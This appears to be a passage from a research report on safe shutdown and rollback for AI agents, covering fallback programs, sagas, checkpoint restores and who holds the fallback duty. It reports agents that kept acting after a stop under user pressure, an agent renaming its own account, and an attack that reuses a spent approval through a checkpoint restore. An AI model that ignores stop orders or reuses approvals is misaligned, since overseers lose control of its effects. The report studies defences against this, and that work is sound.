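They propose that the agent prepare its fallback before it acts. It could set up a script that, if the agent stops, tells the two invitees that the meeting might not take place. The same script would help if an internet outage crashed the agent, leaving it no time to prepare anything.

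They also suggest that users should always be able to start a "graceful shutdown". The shutdown could stop all of the agent's work or only one type of action, for instance by revoking its access to financial accounts. The user should be able to stop any helper agents in the same way, and the agent should not be able to interfere.

For the invoices, a script of this kind could fetch the transfers from the bank and compare them with the ledger. It would be much simpler than the agent and would not depend on the agent's report of what it had done. But the company would have to test and protect the script, because it would also have access to the ledger.

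Shavit and colleagues recognise that planning a fallback gets harder as tasks get longer. An agent stopped after sending two invitations may need only one short message as a fallback, but an agent that has spent a day moving a company's customer records between databases may need a different fallback for each hour of that day. They suggest that the fallback might sometimes require an agent itself, perhaps a separate one. That would bring back part of the original problem, because someone would need to know how to stop the second agent.

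They leave open whether users should approve an action only if it comes with a fallback procedure. That seems a good rule for anything like the invoice run. The comparison script takes little work to write, and without it the company is relying on nobody stopping the agent at a bad moment.

### What a benchmark counts as a safe response

The benchmark *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about what an agent may do after a stop. It tested agents built on 12 models in 1,072 simulated situations covering 16 types of risk. One type, "interruption failure", includes settings such as warehouse transport and medication dispensing. In these tests, someone tells the agent to stop or pause, and a simulated user then presses it to continue, perhaps because the job is nearly done.

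Under this benchmark, a safe agent makes no further changes to the systems it is working on. It holds or cancels queued work, saves a checkpoint, reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit permission to resume. An agent is unsafe if it carries out a queued operation before pausing or updates the status of the work after the stop.

By that standard, making the five marks would probably count as unsafe because it updates the ledger after the stop, while freezing would count as safe even though it leaves 5,000 euros exposed. The benchmark tests whether the agent obeys, but an agent can obey and still leave other people's records in disorder.

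The strict rule still makes sense for the agent itself. A user who presses stop needs to know that it will work, and an agent that can decide what counts as tidying up could use that to keep going. The marks still have to be made, so a separate program should make them. The agent should make them only if the user has chosen a controlled stop, because finishing is then part of the instruction.

The models mostly did well on interruptions. The main judge, itself an AI model, rated an average of 47.1% of test runs unsafe across all 16 types of risk, and interruption failure was among the types with lower rates. One of the additional judges, Llama-4-Maverick, rated an average of 12.3% of the interruption runs unsafe. The rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 91%, and most of the average comes from the model with the highest rate, Llama-3.3-70B. The other eleven models averaged about 5%.

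These figures are rough. Llama-4-Maverick also rated about 85% of runs unsafe for a related risk, slowness to accept corrections, which the main judge placed among the lower-risk types. Human reviewers agreed with the main judge's verdicts 78% of the time. The tools were simulated, and the models are older than today's strongest.

Jia and colleagues also examined four interruption failures. None began in the agent's first two turns, which suggests that these agents stopped at first and gave in to pressure later. The team suggests a lock that disables the tools an agent would need to continue. This amounts to withdrawing the agent's permissions, so stopping would no longer depend on its ability to resist pressure.

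### A candidate definition

The following definition is this report's own proposal. Several of its parts have precedents in the sources above, but none of those sources combines them.

An AI agent is in a minimal risk condition when:

1. **No new effects:** the agent, its helper agents and its queued jobs are no longer changing anything outside themselves.
2. **Consistent systems:** the other systems it was changing agree with one another and with what really happened, or a hold prevents anyone from acting on the parts that don't agree.
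3. **Obligations handed over:** a record outside the agent's control lists everything still to do, and a person or organisation has accepted it.
4. **Permissions withdrawn:** the agent can't start again without someone giving it access.
5. **A stated time:** someone has worked out how long the state will stay safe, and that is longer than recovery should take.

None of the three ways of stopping the invoice run meets all five conditions.

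| Condition | Freeze | Restore the ledger | Make five marks, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new effects | Yes, if nothing is queued | Yes, if nothing is queued | Yes, after the marks |
| Consistent systems | No, 5 invoices are wrong | No, 120 are wrong | Yes |
| Obligations handed over | No | No | No |
| Permissions withdrawn | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| A stated time | No | No | No |

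Making the marks solves the double-payment problem, but the company still owes 80,000 euros on the other 80 invoices. If nobody knows that the agent has stopped, those suppliers will wait until one of them complains. A full stop would take a few more steps:

1. The company withdraws the agent's access to the bank and stops any helper agents.
2. A fallback program, written before the run, waits until the bank has accepted or rejected every transfer already sent.
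3. The program compares the bank's list with the ledger and makes the five missing marks.
4. It lists the 80 unpaid invoices with their due dates and the reason for the stop, and an employee accepts the list.
5. The company withdraws the agent's remaining permissions, and the program's as well.

Waiting for the bank matters because the agent may be stopped after it sends a transfer but before the bank answers. The true number of transfers could then be 121, and only the bank's records would show it.

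The five marks are new effects, but they don't break the first condition because the definition describes the end state. Getting there can involve action, just as a car has to keep moving to reach the hard shoulder.

The definition works less well for agents that provide a continuous service, because "no new effects" could be the most dangerous state. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would leave the plants down, and restoring their capacity would take days. Shavit and colleagues raise the similar case of a malfunctioning agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

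Such an agent is more like a drone than a car, because it has to keep going until something else can take over. Its minimal risk condition would be a handover to a simpler system or to people, and its permissions would be withdrawn only afterwards. The obligation in the third condition would be to provide the service. Perez proposes a legal duty on hospitals, banks and utilities to keep up a defined minimum of service when AI fails, which would give the agent something to hand over to.

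### Attainable and expected conditions for agents

A company could weaken the definition by building an agent that can only freeze and then claiming that freezing was the best it could do. Bryant Walker Smith's distinction for cars rules out that claim, because the expected condition is set without regard to the system's own limits. Applying the distinction to an agent and its fallback program is again this report's own proposal.

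| Event during the stop | Attainable condition | Expected condition | Has the agent's system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger goes offline | The bank blocks further payments, and an employee gets a list | The same | No |
| The fallback program is on the agent's server, which crashes | Freeze with five marks missing | All five conditions met | Yes |
| The company never wrote a fallback program | Freeze with five marks missing | All five conditions met | Yes |

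As with cars, it can be hard to tell where the system ends. A ledger that an outside firm runs is plainly part of the surroundings, but one the company built for the agent may be part of the system. Even listing the agent's parts before the first run would not settle who is responsible when one of them fails.

### Entering, staying and recovering

The international code for autonomous ships divides a fallback into entering a safe state, staying in it and recovering from it. The steps of the full stop cover entering the safe state. Staying in it is easier to overlook, because a stopped program doesn't look as if it could get worse.

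Perez gives a railway example of what can go wrong. On the night of 5 July 2013, a freight train with 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and left its electrical breakers off, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure fell, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train rolled down into the town, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

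The train was safe only while the locomotive ran, and the people who shut the locomotive down were dealing with a different danger. The same could happen to an agent on a smaller scale. A hold on the five invoices might expire at midnight, or an engineer who doesn't know about the stop might restart a server and release the jobs queued on it. The record should name what the safe state depends on as well as how long it lasts.

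In the invoice example, suppose the first of the 80 unpaid invoices is due in six days and the accounts department needs two. The state stays safe for six days, with four to spare. If the ledger is offline and the bank has blocked the whole account, wages can't go out either. With payday tomorrow, that state is safe for only one day, even though the block is a stronger measure than the hold.

Canada's response to the disaster focused largely on keeping parked trains in place. For example, the regulator ordered operators to remove the reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel, from unattended locomotives. This is much like withdrawing an AI agent's permissions, because in both cases a person has to restore something before the system can act again.

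The 737 MAX's return to service is a better model for recovery than anything in AI law. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez found no AI rule that specifies who may put a stopped system back into service, or on what evidence.

Before the agent resumes paying invoices, someone outside it should confirm that the cause of the stop has gone and that the bank and the ledger still agree. The agent should then get access to only the 80 unpaid invoices. If it gets back the original instruction to pay all 200, it could pay the other 120 again unless it checks the marks first.

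## How well can an AI agent's half-finished work be undone?

A clean stop can mean finishing a few steps, as with the unmarked invoices. Sometimes it is better to undo the steps already taken, for example when an agent has booked two parts of a trip and can't book the third. Rolling back the company's own records wouldn't cancel those bookings, so they need separate compensating actions.

### Sagas

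The standard way to organise compensation is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987 for long-running database work. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, restate the idea and apply it to AI agents. A saga splits a task into steps T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect on its own. Every step has a compensating step, C1 to Cn. If the task fails after step *j*, the system runs

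*Cj, Cj−1, …, C2, C1*

Their main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Book the flight to Berlin | C1: cancel it and pay any fee |
| T2 | Book a hotel in Berlin | C2: cancel under the hotel's policy |
| T3 | Book the train to Cologne | C3: cancel under the railway's policy |
| T4 | Book a hotel in Cologne | C4: cancel under the hotel's policy |
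| T5 | Book the flight home | C5: cancel it and pay any fee |

If no hotel in Cologne has a room, the system undoes the three steps that have already taken effect, cancelling the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For instance, a program that closes an account before refunding a payment made from it may have nowhere to send the money.

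Even a saga that works perfectly doesn't restore the original state. The traveller may have paid three cancellation fees, and the Berlin hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime. Databases can avoid this by locking records until the whole task is complete, but an AI agent booking travel can't lock an airline's and a hotel's records for hours.

### Why long tasks are hard to undo

A saga fully undoes a task only if every compensation works. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* succeed is *pⁿ*. For 20 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one attempt in five would leave at least one step not undone.

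| Success rate of each compensation | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To undo 20 steps with 99% reliability, each compensation would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

Retrying helps when failures are temporary. If a second attempt also succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of undoing all 20 steps rises to 99.8%. But retrying can't undo a permanent step, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. The compensation must also be safe to repeat, because a repeated refund could pay the customer twice.

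Treating the compensations as independent is a simplification. If all 20 are refunds through one payment service, they will mostly succeed or fail together. The chance of a complete undo is then closer to 99%, but a failure would leave all 20 payments unrefunded instead of one.

### Planning the compensation in advance

In SagaLLM, a language model drafts a travel plan and the user approves it. The system turns the plan into a saga with a compensation for each booking. It stores each step's inputs, results and reasons outside the model, because models can lose track of earlier details in long tasks. It records which steps depend on which, so it can cancel only the affected part of the trip after a failure.

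Chang and Geng tested the system on four scheduling problems from their own benchmark and compared it with four language models working alone. In one problem, friends have to reach a wedding venue for photographs at 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times around Boston airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leave for the airport after the alert, although under the original schedule he had arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of what it has already done could easily cancel the wrong bookings.

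The paper reports that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, although OpenAI's o1 also found a workable but cautious plan. The comparison is mostly descriptive, the models date from early 2025, and no test involved cancelling a real booking. The results support keeping the history outside the model, but they don't include a success rate for the calculation above.

### Adding compensation to an existing agent

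SagaLLM relies on language models to find the right compensation and its inputs, so a model's mistake could send a cancellation with the wrong booking number. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this work into ordinary program code that developers can add to an existing agent.

The added code sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. When a call fails, RAC goes through three responses:

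1. It retries, if the failure looks temporary.
2. It looks for another tool that could do the same job.
3. It undoes the completed calls in reverse order.

RAC looks for a compensation first in the tool's own description, then in definitions from the developer, and uses a language model only if neither contains one. It then adds to the agent's context a summary of what it undid, so an agent about to charge a customer for changing a reservation can see that the change didn't go through.

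The team compared RAC with SagaLLM and other methods on simulated customer service and planning problems, adding tool failures and some cases with no solution. On complex problems, RAC did at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery by language models, both in time and the amount of text the models had to process.

RAC treats a tool without a known compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it seems the wrong default for safety. A tool that sends emails may have no compensation because nobody can unsend an email. RAC would skip it and could then report a complete rollback. It would be safer to treat tools without a known compensation as irreversible until someone has classified them.

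In the published pseudocode, a failed compensation ends the rollback and produces an error report for the user. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being undone successfully, a rollback that stops at the first failure leaves about two steps in place on average, compared with 0.2 if it continues with the rest. An earlier step may be unsafe to undo while a later one still depends on it, but the rollback can still undo unrelated steps.

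### Holding irreversible effects back

No later action can recall the email confirming the trip to the traveller, so it is better not to send it until the bookings are certain. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this by sorting an agent's actions into three main kinds.

| Kind of action | While the task is running | If the task succeeds | If it fails |
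|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a hotel booking | Takes effect at once | The booking stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable, such as writing a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email or a transfer | Atomix holds it | Atomix releases it | Atomix discards it |

The moment of release is called commitment. Before committing, Atomix also waits until no other agent's earlier work on the same booking or record can still arrive. Otherwise, one agent might confirm a hotel date that another was changing.

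The main test used GPT-4.1 on 30 customer service tasks in a simulated shop. Each tool call had a 30% chance of an injected fault, a rate meant as a stress test rather than a realistic estimate. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicate or unresolved effects. Atomix had clean successes in 17 of 30 runs (57%), while most of the alternatives, including saga-style compensation, had them in 0% to 7% of runs.

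But one simpler method, which restores a checkpoint and replays the work, succeeded in 16 of 30 runs. This is a statistical tie, so the test gives little reason to prefer Atomix for recovery from faults alone. The better argument for it comes from another test, in which Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of 500 invalid ones. (Zero leaks in 500 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.)

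These results depend on every action with an effect passing through Atomix, developers labelling each tool correctly, and the program coordinating the agents accurately reporting when earlier work has finished. For example, if a developer mislabels an email tool as reversible, the email goes out at once.

Holding actions back also limits what an agent can do. Atomix notifies the agent that an email is queued, but an agent negotiating with a supplier needs a reply to its first email before it can write the second. Developers would have to divide such a task into smaller units, each with its own point of no return. Atomix also can't guarantee that several held actions will either all take effect or all fail. If one payment goes through and the next fails, it can only report a partial commitment to the operator. Mohammadi and colleagues consider this unavoidable for any system built on top of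 several unrelated services.

In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) apply a similar rule to data analysis. Their system keeps a step only if it passes a check. Otherwise, it discards the changes and tries again. This suits work whose effects stay inside a workspace. They, too, note that outside services often don't support transactions.

### Restoring the agent's memory with its files

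Suppose a coding agent damages a configuration file and notices an hour later. Restoring only the files leaves the agent with a memory of an hour's work that no longer exists, while restoring only the memory leaves the file damaged. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both in a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the files and the memory, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

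They tested this on 82 software engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of requirements, using GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini. The baselines were:

- continuing from the point where the agent got stuck;
- restarting from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts;
- continuing, with a second model checking each action for safety.

Agents that simply continued completed 62.2% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with the smaller model. AgentRewind had the highest success rate with both models and got furthest through the checklists.

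AgentRewind assumes that everything worth restoring is in one folder. It can't undo a network request or a change in an outside service. An agent that emailed a client and then rewound to a point before that would have no memory of the email unless its note mentioned it.

Many failures would also recur after a restore. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored system would have repeated. These counts are approximate because a language model did the analysis. AgentRewind's notes should help with repeated faults, because the agent starts its next attempt with a record of what didn't work.

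Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

### Small changes with an undo agent

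*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate AI agents to detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services, where a failed repair can easily make an outage worse. The repair agent may issue at most 20 commands before the system checks a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, breached service commitments and lost capacity. If the score has risen, an "undo agent" reverses the recorded commands one by one, following a fixed procedure and making no judgements of its own. Otherwise, the changes stay.

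A repair may increase the severity of a problem before reducing it. In one example, the severity goes from 12 to 18 and then down to 9, so the repair stays. In another, it goes from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. The system ends up no worse off by this measure, but customers who tried to order when the severity was 30 may have gone elsewhere.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one benchmark, compared with 6 for the next-best system. In a second benchmark it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2%. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because in eight problems STRATUS relied on the simulated faults disappearing when it restarted the affected component, and many real faults would come back after a restart.

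Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using the 13 problems of the first benchmark.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, without undoing the failed ones | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, undoing each failed one first | 9 of 13 |

The sample is small, but this is the clearest evidence among these designs that undoing is useful in itself. Without undo, each failed repair left the system more damaged for the next attempt. But STRATUS was slower, taking about 812 seconds per problem compared with about 223 for the next-best system.

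The guarantee depends on an undo restoring the earlier state exactly, and on only one agent changing the system at a time. Exact restoration is fairly realistic on modern cloud platforms, which store a description of how the system should look and rebuild the system to match. It is less realistic for data inside an application, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. STRATUS rejects commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

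### Showing the way back before approval

Before an AI agent makes a change, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. The search uses rules, written by hand, for reversing each tool's effects in three simulated customer service settings. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores highest, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence's score is the lowest of these, and POLAR blocks the change if it is below 0.80. Anyone reviewing the decision can see the proposed reversal or the step that can't be reversed.

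The team tested six models in each setting, with 150 runs for every combination, and compared POLAR with unguarded agents and two other safeguards. POLAR raised the average task score (between 0 and 1) above that of the unguarded agents in 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline setting, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. In retail, five of the six did worse, and one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

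This is likely because customers often want things that can't be fully reversed, and an agent that refuses such requests fails the task. The task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so POLAR may have improved safety despite the losses. POLAR can also ask the user to confirm instead of refusing, which seems better for a capable agent, but Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for refusals.

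The proposed recovery sequence is a hypothesis, since POLAR doesn't run or fully simulate it. A mistake in the handwritten rules would also carry over into the verdict. Scoring a sequence by its weakest step ignores its length, so twenty steps that each score 0.99 get 0.99 overall. POLAR's scores aren't probabilities, but if each of those steps had a 1% chance of failing, the sequence would work only 82% of the time.

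### When restoring a checkpoint does harm

Restoring a checkpoint can repeat an action that has already taken effect. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that has to send 500 dollars to someone called Bob:

1. The agent creates a random reference number and makes the transfer.
2. It asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service sends back a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
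3. The software running the agent restores a checkpoint from just before the transfer.
4. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number, and Bob now has 1,000 dollars.

Payment services normally prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a reference that lets the server recognise a repeated request. This works for ordinary programs, which can resend the same request. A language model writes the request anew, and the wording or reference may differ even at settings meant to remove randomness, in which case the bank sees what looks like a second payment.

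In a test with a simulated bank, all ten runs restored from a checkpoint made a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test shows that a restore can cause duplicate payments but not how often this happens. They also collected users' reports about 12 widely used agent frameworks (software for building and running agents) and found that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

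A restore can also revive a permission the agent has already used. Suppose a manager issues a single-use approval for deleting one customer's data. After the agent deletes the data, a dishonest employee restores the agent to the moment it received the approval, then tells it to delete a different customer's data. This attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed every time when the server kept a list of used approvals. The list has to be stored where the restore won't roll it back.

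ACRFence, the proposed remedy, would record irreversible actions in a log kept outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log.

| New request | Response |
|---|---|
| The same in substance, such as the same payment with a new reference number | Return the recorded answer without acting again |
| Different in substance, such as a new recipient | Block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task |
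| Uses an approval that is already spent | Warn the agent before it makes the call |

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested this. The comparison could mistake a new action for a repeat, or a repeat for a new action. Two genuine payments of 1,000 euros to one supplier look much like a payment and its repeat, so the log would need to include the invoice numbers. An attacker might also word a request so that the second model misclassifies it.

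Other researchers are trying to define a correct restore. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out computer-checkable rules for saving, interrupting and resuming an agent's work, tests five frameworks against them, and provides a repair.

### Does anyone measure recovery?

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on AI agents that keep information from one session to the next. It finds that researchers mostly study how agents store and retrieve information, and much less how to repair it. Rollback was the rarest capability. The paper therefore proposes a test that scores how well an agent changes and repairs its stored information, as well as the quality of its answers. It describes its collection as a map of the field rather than a full census.

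All the designs above deal with recovery, but most of their main tests didn't measure how much a failed task left behind. Atomix is the main exception.

| Design | What the main tests measured | Did they check for leftover effects? |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Whether new schedules kept to the constraints | No |
| RAC | Time and text processed | In part, through added failures |
| Atomix | Tasks completed with nothing left over | Yes |
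| AgentRewind | Tasks completed | Only if leftovers made the final check fail |
| STRATUS | Faults repaired | Only through alerts, failed requests and unhealthy components |
| POLAR | Average task score | Not directly |
| ACRFence | Duplicate payments and reused approvals | Yes, but only for the attacks |

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, measures recovery directly. It runs each task twice under matched conditions, once normally and once with a fault, to separate agents that failed to recover from agents that couldn't do the task anyway. In the main study, an outside service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation got lost, so the agent had to work out whether the action had happened.

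Across 2,880 pairs of runs, the agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when no fault occurred. When a fault did occur, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of runs.

Idempotency keys raised recovery to 100% on tasks where the service supported them, including a wire transfer and a subscription renewal. But only three of the 12 tasks used such a service, so duplicates across all tasks fell only to 45.4%. A company that attaches a key to every request still can't make another organisation's server check the key.

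Keeping a local log hardly helped, and duplicates occurred in 51.7% of runs. In this test, the log showed that the agent had sent the request, but the recovery program couldn't check whether the service had acted on it. ACRFence's log would have the same gap. It needs an entry for "outcome unknown" and a way to look up the outcome, as the fallback program does in the invoice example by checking the bank's records.

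The main study used two small Llama models, which are far weaker than today's best. A stronger model may be more likely to check its past requests before it tries again, although two commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. No model can check past requests on a service that offers no way to look them up.

UndoBench mostly measures whether an agent can still finish a task correctly, which is different from undoing one. Sah and colleagues define a category for faults that occur during a compensation, but their experiments don't cover it. The 99% in the saga calculation is therefore still an assumption. Information from real companies is also scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliable cloud software, found only one study of agent applications in real use. Most of the evidence came from code repositories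 and test systems.

### What no design can undo

None of these systems can undo an email that reveals a secret, a transfer to a thief or a deletion without a backup. They also cannot undo physical actions, such as giving a patient a drug, or anything a person has already done because of a false message.

Compensation may soften the result, for instance with an apology or damages, but the safeguards that matter most have to come before the action.

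The simplest safeguard is to put the irreversible step last. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of failing, and only one of them, sending an email, can't be undone. If the email goes first, there is a 17% chance that at least one of the other 19 steps will fail. If it goes last, the agent can still cancel everything when an earlier step fails. When a task has two irreversible steps, one has to go first, so the agent should check beforehand that the second is likely to work.

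Developers can also make some irreversible actions reversible, as with the one-hour hold on transfers or the files that STRATUS moves to a backup. This usually takes only a little extra storage or time.

Before an irreversible action, the program that runs the agent should record what is about to happen, so that a crash can't erase the only evidence. The program, rather than the model, should also generate the action's reference number from something stable, such as the invoice number for a payment. If a restored agent tries to pay the invoice again, it would then send the same reference, and a bank that supports idempotency keys would recognise the repeat. If the model makes up the number, it may choose a different one after the restore, and the bank may treat the repeat as a new payment.

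An agent can start a large batch with a single item. A mistake in an email to 200 customers is much less serious if the agent sends one copy and waits for someone to check it before sending the other 199.

Finally, any approval should cover the exact message or payment that will go out, and the server should accept each approval only once. An agent may rewrite its request after a crash or restore, and the new version needs a new approval.

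## Who should hold the fallback duty for an AI agent?

Approvals, logs and fallback programs help only if somebody sets them up before an agent starts and uses them when it fails. That duty could fall to the user who gives the agent its task, the organisation that deploys it, the owner of the environment it runs in, the developer, or the agent itself. One company can hold several of these roles, for example if it builds an agent and runs it on its own servers.

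### The case for each candidate

The user knows what the task is for. If an agent can't find a hotel in Cologne, the traveller can decide whether a trip to Berlin alone is still worth taking. The user also has the right to cancel the bookings, and relying on the user requires no extra staff.

The deploying organisation chooses the agent, its permissions and the people who supervise it. It has contracts with its bank and suppliers, so it can ask for a refund. Britain's law on self-driving cars and the proposed US drone rules also rely on an organisation. For someone subscribing to an agent at home, the nearest equivalent is the company that sells the service.

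The owner of the environment, such as a cloud company, controls the server and the network. It can stop an agent that ignores instructions, and it doesn't have to understand the task to do so.

The developer can see the same fault in many customers' agents and is usually the only party that can correct the model. But the developer can't normally see a customer's ledger, and most customers wouldn't want it to.

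The agent can act faster than any person and may have the fullest record of what it has done. It may also be the first to find that a task is impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training that rewards models for asking for clarification or stopping safely in that situation. But like an automated car, the agent can hold the duty only in the engineering sense, and a person or company would still be legally responsible.

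### What the autonomy levels leave out

SAE's levels for cars specify who performs the fallback. Two similar scales for AI agents do so only in part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, bases its five levels on the user's role. Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, modelled six levels on SAE's in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* and offered them as a starting point for discussion.

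| Level | Knight Institute essay | Reavis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No such level | The AI only advises, and people act |
| 1 | The user leads, and the agent helps on request | A person approves every action |
| 2 | They share the work, and the user can take over at any time | A person approves a plan and can pause or cancel it |
| 3 | The agent leads and consults the user, who can pause it | The agent decides within set limits and refers anything beyond them to people |
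| 4 | The agent contacts the user when it is stuck or needs approval | People watch for anomalies and have a kill switch |
| 5 | The user can watch, and has only an emergency off-switch | The agent sets its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for companies today |

Both scales give someone a role when an agent gets stuck or misbehaves, but neither defines the state the agent should reach or specifies who restores half-finished work. Reavis mentions rollback to a checkpoint at level 2 without assigning it to anyone. The Knight Institute essay leaves open how to design the off-switch.

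The gap matters most at the higher levels. A level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, but Reavis's level 4 agent depends on people to monitor it, perhaps around the clock, and stop it quickly. Those people therefore have little to do until something goes wrong, when they must act at once.

The Knight Institute essay also allows the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent that asks for help may not reach a person. The essay proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Such a certificate could also name a person or organisation responsible for unfinished work.

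### The Singapore Consensus

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda on AI safety, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). One of them, interruptibility, means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls.

They divide the work as follows:

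- The developer builds shutdown and override controls that work outside the agent's own reasoning.
- The deployer decides how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes.
- Whoever controls the execution environment, where the agent runs, must reverse the agent's effects when necessary as well as halt it. This may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

Making one party responsible for both halting and reversing makes sense for a coding agent whose work stays in an isolated workspace, because the same party controls the workspace and its backups. It works less well for payments. In the invoice example, a cloud company may control the server, but the bank controls the transfers. If the cloud company also hosts the ledger, it could restore it, but that would expose 120 invoices to double payment. The company that owes the money has to decide what to reverse, and it needs the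 bank's help.

The words "or both" could also lead each party to leave the job to the other, just as the railway staff at Lewisham could each assume that somebody else would declare the trains stranded. A contract between the deployer and the platform should therefore specify which actions each must reverse.

Bengio and colleagues also advise cloud platforms to clear an agent's memory when a session ends. This keeps one customer's data from reaching the next, but the memory may contain the only record of what the agent had left to do. The platform should save a protected copy before clearing it. The companion report leaves agent retirement, including how to preserve evidence, for future work.

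### 150 actions in five minutes

Suppose an agent acts every two seconds and its user needs five minutes to notice that something is wrong. In that time, the agent takes 150 actions. The invoice agent needs two actions per invoice, so it would pay about 75 invoices, worth 75,000 euros. It would finish all 200 in 13 minutes and 20 seconds.

Five minutes covers only the first term of the time inequality. The user still has to understand the problem and stop the agent before the harm occurs. The user of a level 3 car gets a signal and then at least ten seconds to take over. This agent would take five actions in ten seconds, and its user may get no signal and may be in a meeting. A contract can still make the user responsible, but the user won't be able to prevent much of the harm.

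The effects of an agent's actions matter more than their number. An agent that writes 150 drafts in a private folder has harmed nobody. But if one action in 50 is irreversible, an agent that takes 150 actions will have taken three irreversible ones, on average, before the user notices anything.

One remedy is to slow the agent down at the first sign of trouble. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive systems, and ends with a kill switch. If a monitoring program limited the agent to one action a minute, it would take five actions in five minutes instead of 150. A false alarm would delay the task but wouldn't leave it in disorder, so the monitor could react to fairly weak evidence.

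### When approval before irreversible steps helps

If an agent has to wait for approval before an irreversible step, the user no longer has to react in time to stop it. The step can't do any harm until the user answers, however long that takes.

This works best when irreversible steps are rare. Suppose again that they make up one action in 50 and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. An agent would work for about 100 seconds and then wait 30, so one person could handle at most four agents. If one action in ten were irreversible, each agent would work for 20 seconds between checks. One person could then keep up with only one agent, which would spend 60% of its time waiting.

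Users who see many approval requests also start to accept them without checking. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, regard this approval fatigue as a central weakness. Anthropic's own measurements are more encouraging, because experienced users interrupted their agents more often, even though they also let more actions through automatically.

An employee could check and approve the list of suppliers and amounts once before the run, instead of approving 200 invoice payments separately. A separate program could block any payment that isn't on the list or that repeats an invoice number. The employee could then spend half an hour checking the list without holding up each payment.

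Asking the user for approval doesn't help if nobody has recognised that a step is irreversible, or if the user can't judge the step from the information on the screen. Waiting for approval can also do harm when the task can't be delayed, as with an agent that keeps a water supply running. In those cases, someone still has to be able to stop the agent or take over.

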